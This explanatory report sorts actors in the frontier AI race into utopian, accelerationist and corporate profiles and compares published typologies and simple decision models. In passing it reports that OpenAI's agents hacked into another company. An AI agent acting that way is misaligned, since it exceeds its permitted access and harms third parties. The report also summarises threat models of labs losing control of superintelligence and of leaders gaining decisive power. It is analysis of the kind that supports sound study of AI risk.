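# Ideological profiles of actors in the AI race: utopian, accelerationist and corporate motives and how far they explain behaviour

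## The AI race and the idea of an ideological profile

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few firms that train them. Most of these firms want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though their definitions differ. Some look beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Because the firms watch one another, as do governments, people speak of an AI race, a competition in which firms or states speed up their AI work mainly to get ahead of others or keep up.

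Accounts of the AI race often focus on what its leading figures believe. Some hope AI will transform the world, others value faster development for its own sake, and others want profit and market share. An ideological profile describes an actor by the beliefs and motives that supposedly guide its choices about AI. Competition and ordinary commercial incentives could produce much of the same behaviour even without such beliefs, so a profile is useful only if it adds something to that simpler explanation.

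### The actors

Most accounts of the AI race include five American labs. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude. A group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left to start it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a safe path. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX.

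As of early December 2026, Anthropic has just gone public in the largest stock market listing on record, while OpenAI has postponed its own, probably until 2027, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Commentators disagree about which two companies lead the race. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google, and points to OpenAI's weaker quarterly revenue of $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had named Anthropic and OpenAI.

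Investors and chip suppliers back the labs, and these are often the same companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, $89 billion of it from data centres, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Google owns a stake in Anthropic and competes with it. Working out what a given company gains from the race therefore requires accounting for these holdings.

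The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. American firms and officials often cite these developers as the reason not to slow down.

Governments race too, or say that they should. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples from the United States: a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. But governments can be divided over AI. UnHerd describes the Trump administration's AI policy as the product of factions, with Silicon Valley accelerationists on one side and populists who distrust the people building "machine gods" on the other. Firms also don't always share their government's aims. In 2026 the Pentagon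 wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

### Belief, motive, interest and act

Discussions of what "drives" these people usually conflate four things. A belief about the future is a view of what will happen, for instance that AGI will arrive within a few years. A motive is what a person is trying to bring about or prevent. An interest is whatever would give a person or firm more money, power or security, whether or not anyone is pursuing it. An act is what a person or firm does.

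Amodei is an example. He wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could exist "as early as 2026", which is a belief. He and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), which gives him an interest in the company's growth. Taking the company public was an act. Observers can look up all three, but they have to infer his motive. His belief is not enough to infer it from, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, also take the prospect of AGI seriously and have spent years warning about it.

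Calling AI development a "race" can imply a claim about motive. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, an actor races to AGI only if it acts mainly to get there before others, so a quick series of product launches does not prove that it is racing. In 2025, the two philosophers doubted that a race to AGI in this sense had begun.

An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works, what is good and what should be done. Political scientists emphasise the connections. *The structure of mass political belief systems* starts from the work of Philip Converse, an American social scientist who held that the parts of a belief system constrain one another, so that someone who knows one of a person's attitudes can often predict the next. The connections need not be logical. In many countries people who want more military spending also tend to support capital punishment,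 though neither view follows from the other. An accelerationist in this full sense would have predictable views on regulation and safety testing as well as a liking for progress. Many people have no real opinion on a given issue, as *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* points out, and researchers who work from survey answers can find ideology where there is none. A profile based on a few posts and an interview carries the same risk.

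### Three profiles

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the field into three narratives, while other published work divides it into five groups. This report distinguishes its three profiles by actors' reasons for building advanced AI and for building it fast.

Utopians want AGI because they think it could bring an immensely better world, one that has cured its diseases and grown rich. They could wait for it if they had no rivals. But they argue that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, careful or well-meaning people should get there first, and must therefore keep up with the careless.

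An accelerationist holds that faster technological progress is good in itself, or nearly always good, and that slowing it does harm. According to Prospect, the reasoning is that AI will save lives, so people today owe it to future generations to speed up the research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote one of the best-known statements of this outlook, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". An accelerationist would want faster progress even if there were no rivals.

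The corporate profile fits an actor that pursues AI for revenue, market position or the survival of the firm, whatever it believes about AGI. Keep the Future Human, a campaigning essay, argues that because wages make up a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion, a firm whose AI replaced even a fraction of that labour could earn trillions of dollars a year. A corporate actor moves fast because customers and capital go to whoever has the better product now, and it would slow down if that were more profitable.

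### From belief to conduct

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, makes the strong claim that worldviews shape how billions of dollars flow and which policies get written. Explaining a firm's conduct by its leaders' ideological profile assumes that a belief about AI gives a person a goal, that the goal leads to a decision, and that the firm acts on that decision. This sequence can fail at several points.

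The evidence for an actor's beliefs is mostly what they say, and they may not mean it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China brings American AI firms government patronage and shields them from regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the same message through newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. This shows that the message is useful to the firms, but the speakers may also believe it.

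An actor can also have more than one motive. Africanews notes in a guide to the camps that accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology whose benefits they proclaim. A utopian who owns shares in a lab is in a similar position. When people's beliefs and financial interests both favour the same action, observers cannot tell from the action alone which motivated it.

Other people also have power over the decision. A board can dismiss a chief executive, a parent company can cut a lab's budget, and an investor can decline to fund the next model. OpenAI's founders set up the company to give researchers, not investors, the final say over the technology. In 2023, safety-minded colleagues tried to remove Altman, but he stayed. Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, so his beliefs alone don't determine what his lab does.

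Competition may force every actor to race, whatever its motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning of its supporters as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If two actors both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing gives the higher payoff whether the opponent holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In this game a worried utopian and a profit-seeker would both race, so knowing their motives would not help predict what they do. But the payoffs depend partly on beliefs. A developer who expected AGI to escape control and kill its makers would not rank being the only racer as the best outcome.

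Competition can also determine who leads AI labs. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture compares lab leaders to the head of an oil company who sees no great problem in climate change. The job went to someone with that opinion, and anyone who thought otherwise would have left. If Leahy is right, the leaders' beliefs will match their firms' conduct even if the beliefs don't influence it, because a leader who changed their mind would soon be replaced.

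### Cheap talk, costly action and a test

Much of the evidence consists of statements, so it matters whether actors lose anything by making them. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled firms that could talk before deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. The talk was free, non-binding and unverifiable. It helped the firms coordinate partly, but never fully if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected two views they found among economists, that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible.

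In September 2026, for example, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and the heads of other labs, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, endorsed it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* recounts. By 8 October Anthropic had released a cheaper Claude model, OpenAI had begun to roll out a new ChatGPT interface and Google had announced a workplace agent. These launches are weak evidence of insincerity, because a cheaper model or a new interface need not advance the frontier. The endorsements are also weak evidence of sincerity, because they required almost no sacrifice.

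Costly actions, which give up money, power or position, are better evidence of motive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). An actor can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the outset, for example on testing facilities. It can commit to an ongoing expense, such as continuing checks on how its data centres use their chips. Or it can spend money now on something that may earn it back, such as research into interpretable models. Amodei tied his hands only loosely when he said at the opening of trading that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, because the company would face consequences only if it broke the promise and outsiders could tell.

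Even signals that require large sacrifices can be unreliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about states, but two of the problems it describes also apply to firms. If the eventual prize is big enough, an actor with bad intentions will make the sacrifice and wait. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change, so that a signal that was true when sent is no longer a reliable guide.

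A profile explains an actor's conduct only if it predicts that conduct better than the actor's market position does, meaning its customers, finances, suppliers and rank among its rivals. Much conduct is consistent with both explanations. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* reports that in December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising and shopping tools to improve ChatGPT. Any firm whose lead was shrinking might have done the same. OpenAI's postponed listing is harder to interpret. Altman, who had spoken of concentrating on safety, put it off after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, so the delay looks like a costly choice made for safety. Yet Pejic reports that OpenAI's operating losses were recently 24 times Anthropic's, and a company with such losses has reason to wait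 whatever its chief executive believes.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a better candidate for behaviour that an ideological profile explains, because refusing hurt Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Market position might still explain the refusal if Anthropic's business customers value a reputation for restraint. Testing this would require comparing Anthropic with a rival that has similar customers but a different profile and faces the same demand.

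A change of leader offers another comparison. Jensen Huang, whom Africanews placed in the go-faster camp, resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, and the company did not lose its market position when he left. If Nvidia behaves the same way under his successors, his beliefs probably explained little of its conduct. But the interim chief, Colette Kress, had been his finance chief for 13 years, so continuity under her would be weaker evidence than continuity under an outsider.

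The prediction also has to come before the event, because afterwards a utopian profile can explain both a lab's decision to release a powerful model (it must stay at the frontier to have influence) and a decision to withhold it (it is being careful).

Such comparisons may still understate the role of belief, because belief can create a company's market position. Anthropic exists because its founders distrusted OpenAI's approach to safety. Leahy argues that nobody can understand the race in purely economic terms, and that before the current boom the pursuit of AGI would have made no sense to a Wall Street analyst. This claim is about why people entered the race, so it could be true even if market position predicts nearly everything they have done since.

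## Typologies of the people and firms in the race

Leahy's claim that economics alone cannot explain the race also appears in *The Compendium*, a long introduction to AI risk that he and four co-authors published in 2024. One of its chapters sorts the people trying to build AGI into five groups by motive. Other writers have sorted much the same people by what they expect AI to do, where their ideas came from, or which policies they support. One person can therefore have several labels, some of which seem to contradict each other.

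### Five reasons for building AGI

Leahy described the groups on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Utopists believe that they are the good guys and that, if they build AGI first, they can use it to bring about utopia for everyone. He puts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in this group, and names Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. He also includes many effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and funds much of the work on AI risk. Big Tech means large corporations that want power and understand that AI brings more of it, whether or not their executives believe in utopia. Accelerationists, whom Leahy describes as basically libertarian, think technology is a moral good, so anything in its way must be bad.

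The zealots are a small group who expect AI to replace humanity and welcome it, either because they consider AI a superior species or think humanity deserves to be replaced. Leahy's examples are the AI scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Google co-founder Larry Page, who by Leahy's account called Musk a speciesist for not wanting AI to wipe people out. The opportunists moved from blockchain to AI for the money.

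Leahy admits that the groups overlap, which is inevitable because he uses several criteria. He separates utopists from zealots by the future they want, but defines Big Tech as a type of company and opportunists as people with no commitment to AGI. Page, for example, fits two groups because he is a zealot by belief and a founder of a Big Tech company.

Leahy thinks utopists started the race in small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and that Big Tech then became the main driver, with Google behind DeepMind, Microsoft behind OpenAI and Amazon behind Anthropic. He expected the big companies to absorb the utopists. If he is right, a lab should behave more like its backers as it needs more of their money. Anthropic has instead become a giant company itself, listing at more than $2 trillion. That might still change its conduct in the way Leahy feared, but the pressure would come from its own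 shareholders.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues want humanity to oppose the race, and Leahy told the podcast that he hoped to "drive a wedge" between two sets of people who believe they are allies. He said that policymakers in Washington meet people who warn that AI could kill everyone, and are confused to learn that these people do not want to ban it. The utopist category is useful for this purpose because it groups Anthropic's worried researchers with the people building AI. It is less useful for comparing how careful the labs are, but Leahy sees little point in that comparison and likens it to asking whether Shell is marginally better than Exxon.

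### Sorting by forecast

The Compendium also maintains that the whole race is driven by one belief, that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first. Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote it, returned to this belief in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which sorts experts by what they predict and calls the belief the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader applies its systems to weapons and industry, and could end up with cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defences that make nuclear deterrence worthless. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

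People who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of this story but expect the winner to lose control of its superintelligence, which they think would probably lead to human extinction or permanent subjugation. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect a milder outcome, in which AI takes over some or nearly all human work but separate states and a recognisable economy survive. Humans still take part in that economy, if only as owners and consumers.

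Two questions sort everyone into one of three doctrines. The first is whether AI will overturn the existing economic and political order. People who say no belong to the replacement doctrine. The second question, for those who say yes, is whether AI's makers will keep control of it. Those who think they will belong to the dominance doctrine, and those who think they won't belong to the extinction doctrine. These categories are mutually exclusive in principle, but people hold probabilities, and someone who thinks control will probably work may still see a serious chance that it won't. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge this and name only three people as relatively clean cases: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for dominance; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, for extinction; and the AI scientist Yann LeCun for replacement.

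Amodei is the hardest case to classify because he appears under replacement, dominance and extinction. The paper presents his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the replacement doctrine, and also cites it in the dominance section, in connection with plans for democracies to stay ahead and use their position to promote reform elsewhere. It lists his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, 10% to 25% including deliberate misuse, among the forecasts of extinction.

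Even a clean forecast would not reveal a motive. Some people who expect extinction campaign for a ban, while others join a lab to work on controlling AI. But a forecast does change how much an actor thinks there is to win or lose. Amadori and colleagues apply this to states. A country might take extreme measures to stop a rival from building the first superintelligence if it expects that system to decide everything, and a rival that expects an ordinary technology race would see those measures as a provocation.

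All four authors work either at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, or at Leahy's company Conjecture. Their paper is calmer than the Compendium, but their choice of categories still reflects their main concern. They describe two versions of a world-changing AI in detail, and put everyone who doubts that it is coming into one category. That category includes both optimistic economists who expect workers to be retrained and people who expect almost no human jobs to remain. They concede that it is the most varied of their categories.

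### TESCREAL and its critics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked why anyone wanted to build AGI. They attributed the goal to seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Transhumanists want to use technology to make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived, until they are more than human. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, and they also believed in free markets and limitless expansion. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sharp break in history, and cosmists hope that sentient AIs and uploaded minds will spread through the universe. The Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong to learn to reason better, and many of them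 concluded that AI was the most important thing to work on. Longtermists hold that influencing the far future, which could contain vast numbers of people, matters more than nearly anything happening today.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lays out the paper's historical argument as a timeline. It begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by selective breeding. Julian Huxley popularised the idea of transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. In messages from 1996, leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence.

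The later entries cover funding from these circles to the labs. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and he, Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Thiel, Musk and Altman were among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whose enormous fraud was later exposed.

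The claim about people and money is well supported. Justen, whose employer gets its funding from the largest effective altruist donor, gives nearly the same account without hostility. He writes that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was on the Extropian mailing list with a teenage Yudkowsky, and that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, who invested within weeks. The facts are probably right, since a critic of these movements and someone close to them agree on them.

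Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They make this claim on the page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* at DAIR, Gebru's research institute. It needs more evidence than a line of descent, which cannot establish what today's members think, because people abandon the ideas they started with. Yudkowsky, for example, declared in 1998 that reaching the Singularity as fast as possible was the foundation of his ethics. He now wants to shut AGI development down, although his intellectual ancestry is the same.

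Gebru and Torres also offer a motive that resembles the utopian profile. In their account, the seven ideologies promise paradise if AGI goes well and doom if it goes badly. Believers treat both as reasons to build it, since they want the paradise and think the risk of doom means only the right people can be trusted with the work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that fear of apocalypse drives believers to develop AGI before anyone else does, rather than stopping them. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres's claim is about the people who set the race's goals and fund it. They do not think that everyone in the field holds these beliefs.

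Critics reply that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan gives the example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres both count as members. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are to blame for deaths among the sick and starving. The label "TESCREAL" therefore doesn't show which of them wants to slow down. Brennan also accuses Torres of assuming that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the rest, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk imagining their target as more uniform than it is.

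Another objection comes from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They share some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing, which the acronym obscures, and that blaming a toxic bundle promoted by a cabal is conspiracy thinking.

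Torres argues that the quarrel over pace is superficial, and that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Effective accelerationism is an online movement, begun in 2022, that calls for AI and growth without restraint. Brennan concedes much of this, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats would look much the same to a medieval peasant, because both want to choose rulers by voting.

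Both sides can be right because they explain different things. Shared assumptions about the future may explain why a group of people set out to build a general intelligence rather than translation software or medical tools, but they cannot explain why some members of that group now want to slow down and others to speed up. That depends on whether they expect AGI to stay under control, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree completely about this.

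### The commercial prize

Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human explains why companies invest heavily in AGI without appealing to ideology. He thinks curiosity and a rather vague idealism drove AI research until a few years ago, when it became engineering for some of the world's largest firms and researchers were no longer in charge. The firms speak openly about productivity and profit but, Aguirre argues, say less about why they want general AI in particular. Narrower systems can already make a worker more productive, but AGI could take over the whole job. He describes the companies as reasoning that a worker will not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace the worker's labour.

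He cites as evidence OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". The definition is suggestive, but a lab might choose it simply because economic work is easier to measure than intelligence. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a quarter is also inconclusive. It shows that customers will pay a great deal for AI, but not how many use it to equip their staff and how many use it to replace them.

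Aguirre classifies motives rather than people, so one company can have all of the motives he lists. He writes that governments talk about economic and scientific leadership while their military planners privately ask how to get AGI first. He finds a single assumption beneath these motives, that intelligence is power, and says each racer is confident that it would be the best holder of that power. His account starts from wages but comes close to the Compendium's claim about what propels the race. He also shares the Compendium's purpose, since he wrote his essay to argue that nobody should build AGI under present conditions.

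### Policy camps and tribes

In September 2026, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, several news organisations published guides to the factions. The guides sort mostly by policy, because readers wanted to know who was on which side. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, describes two warring camps and a cautious middle. In the version Africanews ran, Amodei represents the doomers inside the industry, alongside outsiders such as Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky. Andreessen represents the accelerationists, along with the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle because, according to AFP, large corporations do not want to be on the wrong side of a political fight.

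TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), written by Katie McQue for the broadcaster NPR, separates two groups of enthusiasts, effective accelerationists and the "tech right". Effective accelerationists are optimists about technology. The tech right agrees with them on speed and regulation but also has a nationalist aim, American dominance over China. McQue puts Sacks, Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the tech right. The populist right, also part of Trump's coalition, distrusts the AI companies.

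The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026) places Altman and Musk in a category for people who have changed their minds. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, had softened that position by mid-2025, and publicly supported a slower pace in September 2026, after OpenAI's systems had broken into another company. Musk signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI experiments and founded xAI three months later. A policy camp is based on a person's latest public position, and Musk's support for a pause was a poor guide to what he did next.

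In her guide *The AI Factions*, Kate Gage, the director of the Higher Ground Institute, counts six factions. She observes that five are defined by their view of what AI is, while the sixth, the AI populists, is defined by its view of who has power. She also warns that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another, so a person's support for AI safety does not identify their camp.

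Justen groups people by community. To count as one of his tribes, people must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as conferences, funders or online forums. His tribes are AI safety, an ethics camp concerned with bias and exploitation, effective accelerationism, the tech right and Trump's populist base. He leaves out the academics who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for that view. Purely corporate actors cannot belong to a tribe, however much they spend on AI, because they see it as a product. Justen discloses that his employer's funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a major player in his story.

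The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Do the categories exclude each other? | Authors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy and colleagues | Reasons for wanting AGI, and type of organisation | No, and Leahy admits it | Campaign against the race |
| Amadori and colleagues | Forecasts | In principle, though many experts hedge | Work at ControlAI and Conjecture |
| Gebru and Torres | Ancestry of ideas, funders and founders | No, many people belong to several | Oppose building AGI; Torres is a former longtermist |
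| Keep the Future Human | Motives of firms and states | No, one firm can have them all | Argues against building AGI |
| Africanews (AFP) | Stance on danger and speed | Yes, with a loose middle | News agency |
| TPR (NPR) | Worldview and policy | No, accelerationists and the tech right overlap | Broadcaster |
| The New York Times | Position on pace | Yes, at any one date | Newspaper |
| Gage | Beliefs about AI, and for one faction about power | Not strictly | Runs the Higher Ground Institute |
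| Justen | Community | Loosely | Employer funded by a major player in the guide |

### Five people in each scheme

The table places the same five people in the main schemes to show how far the schemes agree. Where a writer does not name a person, the table gives the placement that follows most naturally from the scheme and marks it as inferred.

| Person | Leahy's groups | Three doctrines | TESCREAL | Press guides and Justen |
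|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Utopist (inferred) | Replacement, but signed a statement on extinction risk | Quoted as promising utopia | Cautious middle (AFP); shifted (New York Times) |
| Amodei | Utopist | All three | Linked through Anthropic's early funders | Doomer (AFP); "slow down" (New York Times); AI safety, disputed (Justen) |
| Hassabis | Utopist, now inside Big Tech (inferred) | None, but signed the same statement | Linked through DeepMind's early funders | In the middle (New York Times) |
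| Andreessen | Accelerationist (inferred) | Replacement | Member | Accelerationist (AFP); tech right (NPR, Justen) |
| Zuckerberg | Big Tech (inferred) | None | Not among the listed figures | Not placed by AFP or Justen |

Amodei's labels look the most contradictory, since Leahy calls him a utopist and AFP calls him a doomer. Both fit, because Leahy's label refers to his hope for a far better world and AFP's to his fear of a catastrophe. Neither label alone predicts his behaviour well. Someone who knew only that Amodei was a doomer would not expect him to run a leading lab, and someone who knew only that he was a utopist might not expect him to ask the whole industry to slow down.

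Under the three doctrines, Altman and Amodei fall into the same group as Andreessen, because all three men have written about a future in which AI does much of today's work and the economy carries on. Despite this shared forecast, they favour opposite policies on pace. Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, while Andreessen funds campaigns against regulation.

The typologies label Andreessen consistently, except for TESCREAL, which groups him with Yudkowsky. He is easy to classify because his beliefs about technology, his investments and his politics are aligned. For the reason given earlier, this alignment also makes him a poor test of whether belief matters.

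Hassabis is harder to place as an individual. TESCREAL is linked to him through DeepMind's early investors, and AFP through his employer. Globaia's lists of leading figures for the seven ideologies include none of these five people, which suggests that TESCREAL is a better description of the circles the labs came from than of the people who now run them.

Zuckerberg barely appears in these typologies, although he heads Meta, which has set up a lab to pursue superintelligence. Most of the typologies start from manifestos, open letters and movements, so they best cover people who write and sign things. An executive who treats AI mainly as business leaves less of that material, so the typologies probably underrate the corporate profile.

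Firms are even harder to label than people, because their leaders can hold different views. Whether OpenAI counts as utopian or accelerationist depends on whether Brockman or Altman is taken to run it. Brockman organised a LessWrong reading group before he helped to found OpenAI, which places his background among people who worry about AI. McQue now lists him in the tech right, as a founder, with Andreessen and Horowitz, of a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. Altman has endorsed a slowdown.

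### Three profiles and two additions

The utopian, accelerationist and corporate profiles draw on the parts of these typologies that concern motive. The first two are almost the same as Leahy's utopists and accelerationists. The corporate profile combines his Big Tech and opportunist groups, because both pursue AI for what its owners could gain. The largest possible gain is the prize Aguirre describes, replacing labour. Yudkowsky, the ethics camp and the populists fit none of the profiles because they are not trying to build AGI.

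The profiles can overlap, as Leahy's groups can. On the evidence so far, Amodei is mainly utopian and Andreessen mainly accelerationist. Altman and Hassabis both look like a mixture of utopian and corporate, in Hassabis's case partly because of his employer. Zuckerberg counts as corporate only because there is no evidence of another profile. These are guesses, and evidence from private records, or from decisions that required a sacrifice, could overturn any of them.

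Two beliefs are found across the profiles. The first is the dominance view, that whoever first builds very advanced AI gains decisive power over everyone else. A utopian who holds it has a reason to want careful people in the lead. An accelerationist who holds it may become a nationalist, as the tech right did, and a company may conclude that second place is worth nothing. The belief makes any of them more willing to race, so an observer who ignores it will attribute too much of their behaviour to their profile. Talk of beating China is weak evidence that someone holds this view, though. Justen points out that AI safety advocates invoke China to justify strict controls on chip exports, while the tech right invokes it to justify selling the chips.

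Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over from humanity. Leahy puts its adherents in a separate group, but they can have any of the three motives. The anonymous account that popularised effective accelerationism called itself post-humanist and wrote that consciousness would have to move to non-biological material to reach the stars. A utopian might count digital minds among those who will enjoy the better world. The corporate example is Page, who built one of the largest companies on Earth. Successionism makes losing control of AI seem less bad to the people who hold it. It does not necessarily make them want to hurry, because someone who wants AI to inherit the world could still care a great deal about which AI does.

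## What each profile implies about acceptable risk: decision and race models

A small calculation can show how a belief about AI affects the risk an actor will accept. Suppose an actor can either build a very advanced AI or leave the world as it is. The actor values the world as it is at 1, a successful AI at V and a catastrophe at 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building has an expected value (its average worth, weighted by probability) of (1 − p)V. An actor who maximises expected value builds when (1 − p)V is more than 1.

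### One actor, then a rival

Suppose an actor thinks success would make the world a fifth better, so V is 1.2, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Building is then worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is less than 1, so the actor abstains.

A rival can change the actor's choice. In this example, the actor thinks that if it abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build instead, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The actor does not mind who succeeds, so the rival's success is also worth 1.2. Abstaining is now worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.856. Building is still worth 0.96, so the actor builds, although its hopes, fears and values have not changed. Any chance above 25% that the rival will build would be enough to make the actor build.

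Elon Musk has described a change of this kind. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes him as saying that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the film *Terminator* real, but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". If that is accurate, the change was in his estimate of what other people would do. However, Musk owns an AI company, the explanation is flattering, and he risked nothing by giving it.

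Competition changed the decision only because the actor also believed that it was more careful than its rival and that its own success would stop the rival. If the rival's risk were also 20%, abstaining would be worth 0.964 and the actor would narrowly abstain. If the rival would still go ahead after the actor succeeded, with the same 90% probability and 30% risk, building would be worth only about 0.70 and the actor should again abstain. The first belief is the utopian's claim that careful people should build first, and the second is close to the dominance view.

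### One number for each profile

The table leaves out the rival and changes one number at a time. For the corporate actor, 1 is the firm's present value, 0 is bankruptcy, and success doubles that value.

| Actor | Value of success | Risk of catastrophe | Value of building | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.2 | 20% | 0.96 | 17% |
| Utopian | 3 | 20% | 2.4 | 67% |
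| Accelerationist | 1.2 | 1% | 1.188 | 17% |
| Corporate | 2, to the firm | 20% | 1.6 | 50% |

All three would build even without rivals, but different evidence would change their minds. The accelerationist here values success no more than the cautious actor does, and would stop on learning that the risk was 20%. The utopian already accepts that figure, and would stop only on learning that the benefits were much smaller or that the risk was above two-thirds. The corporate actor would respond to new findings about danger only if they affected the firm's own losses, so a change in the law might influence its decision more.

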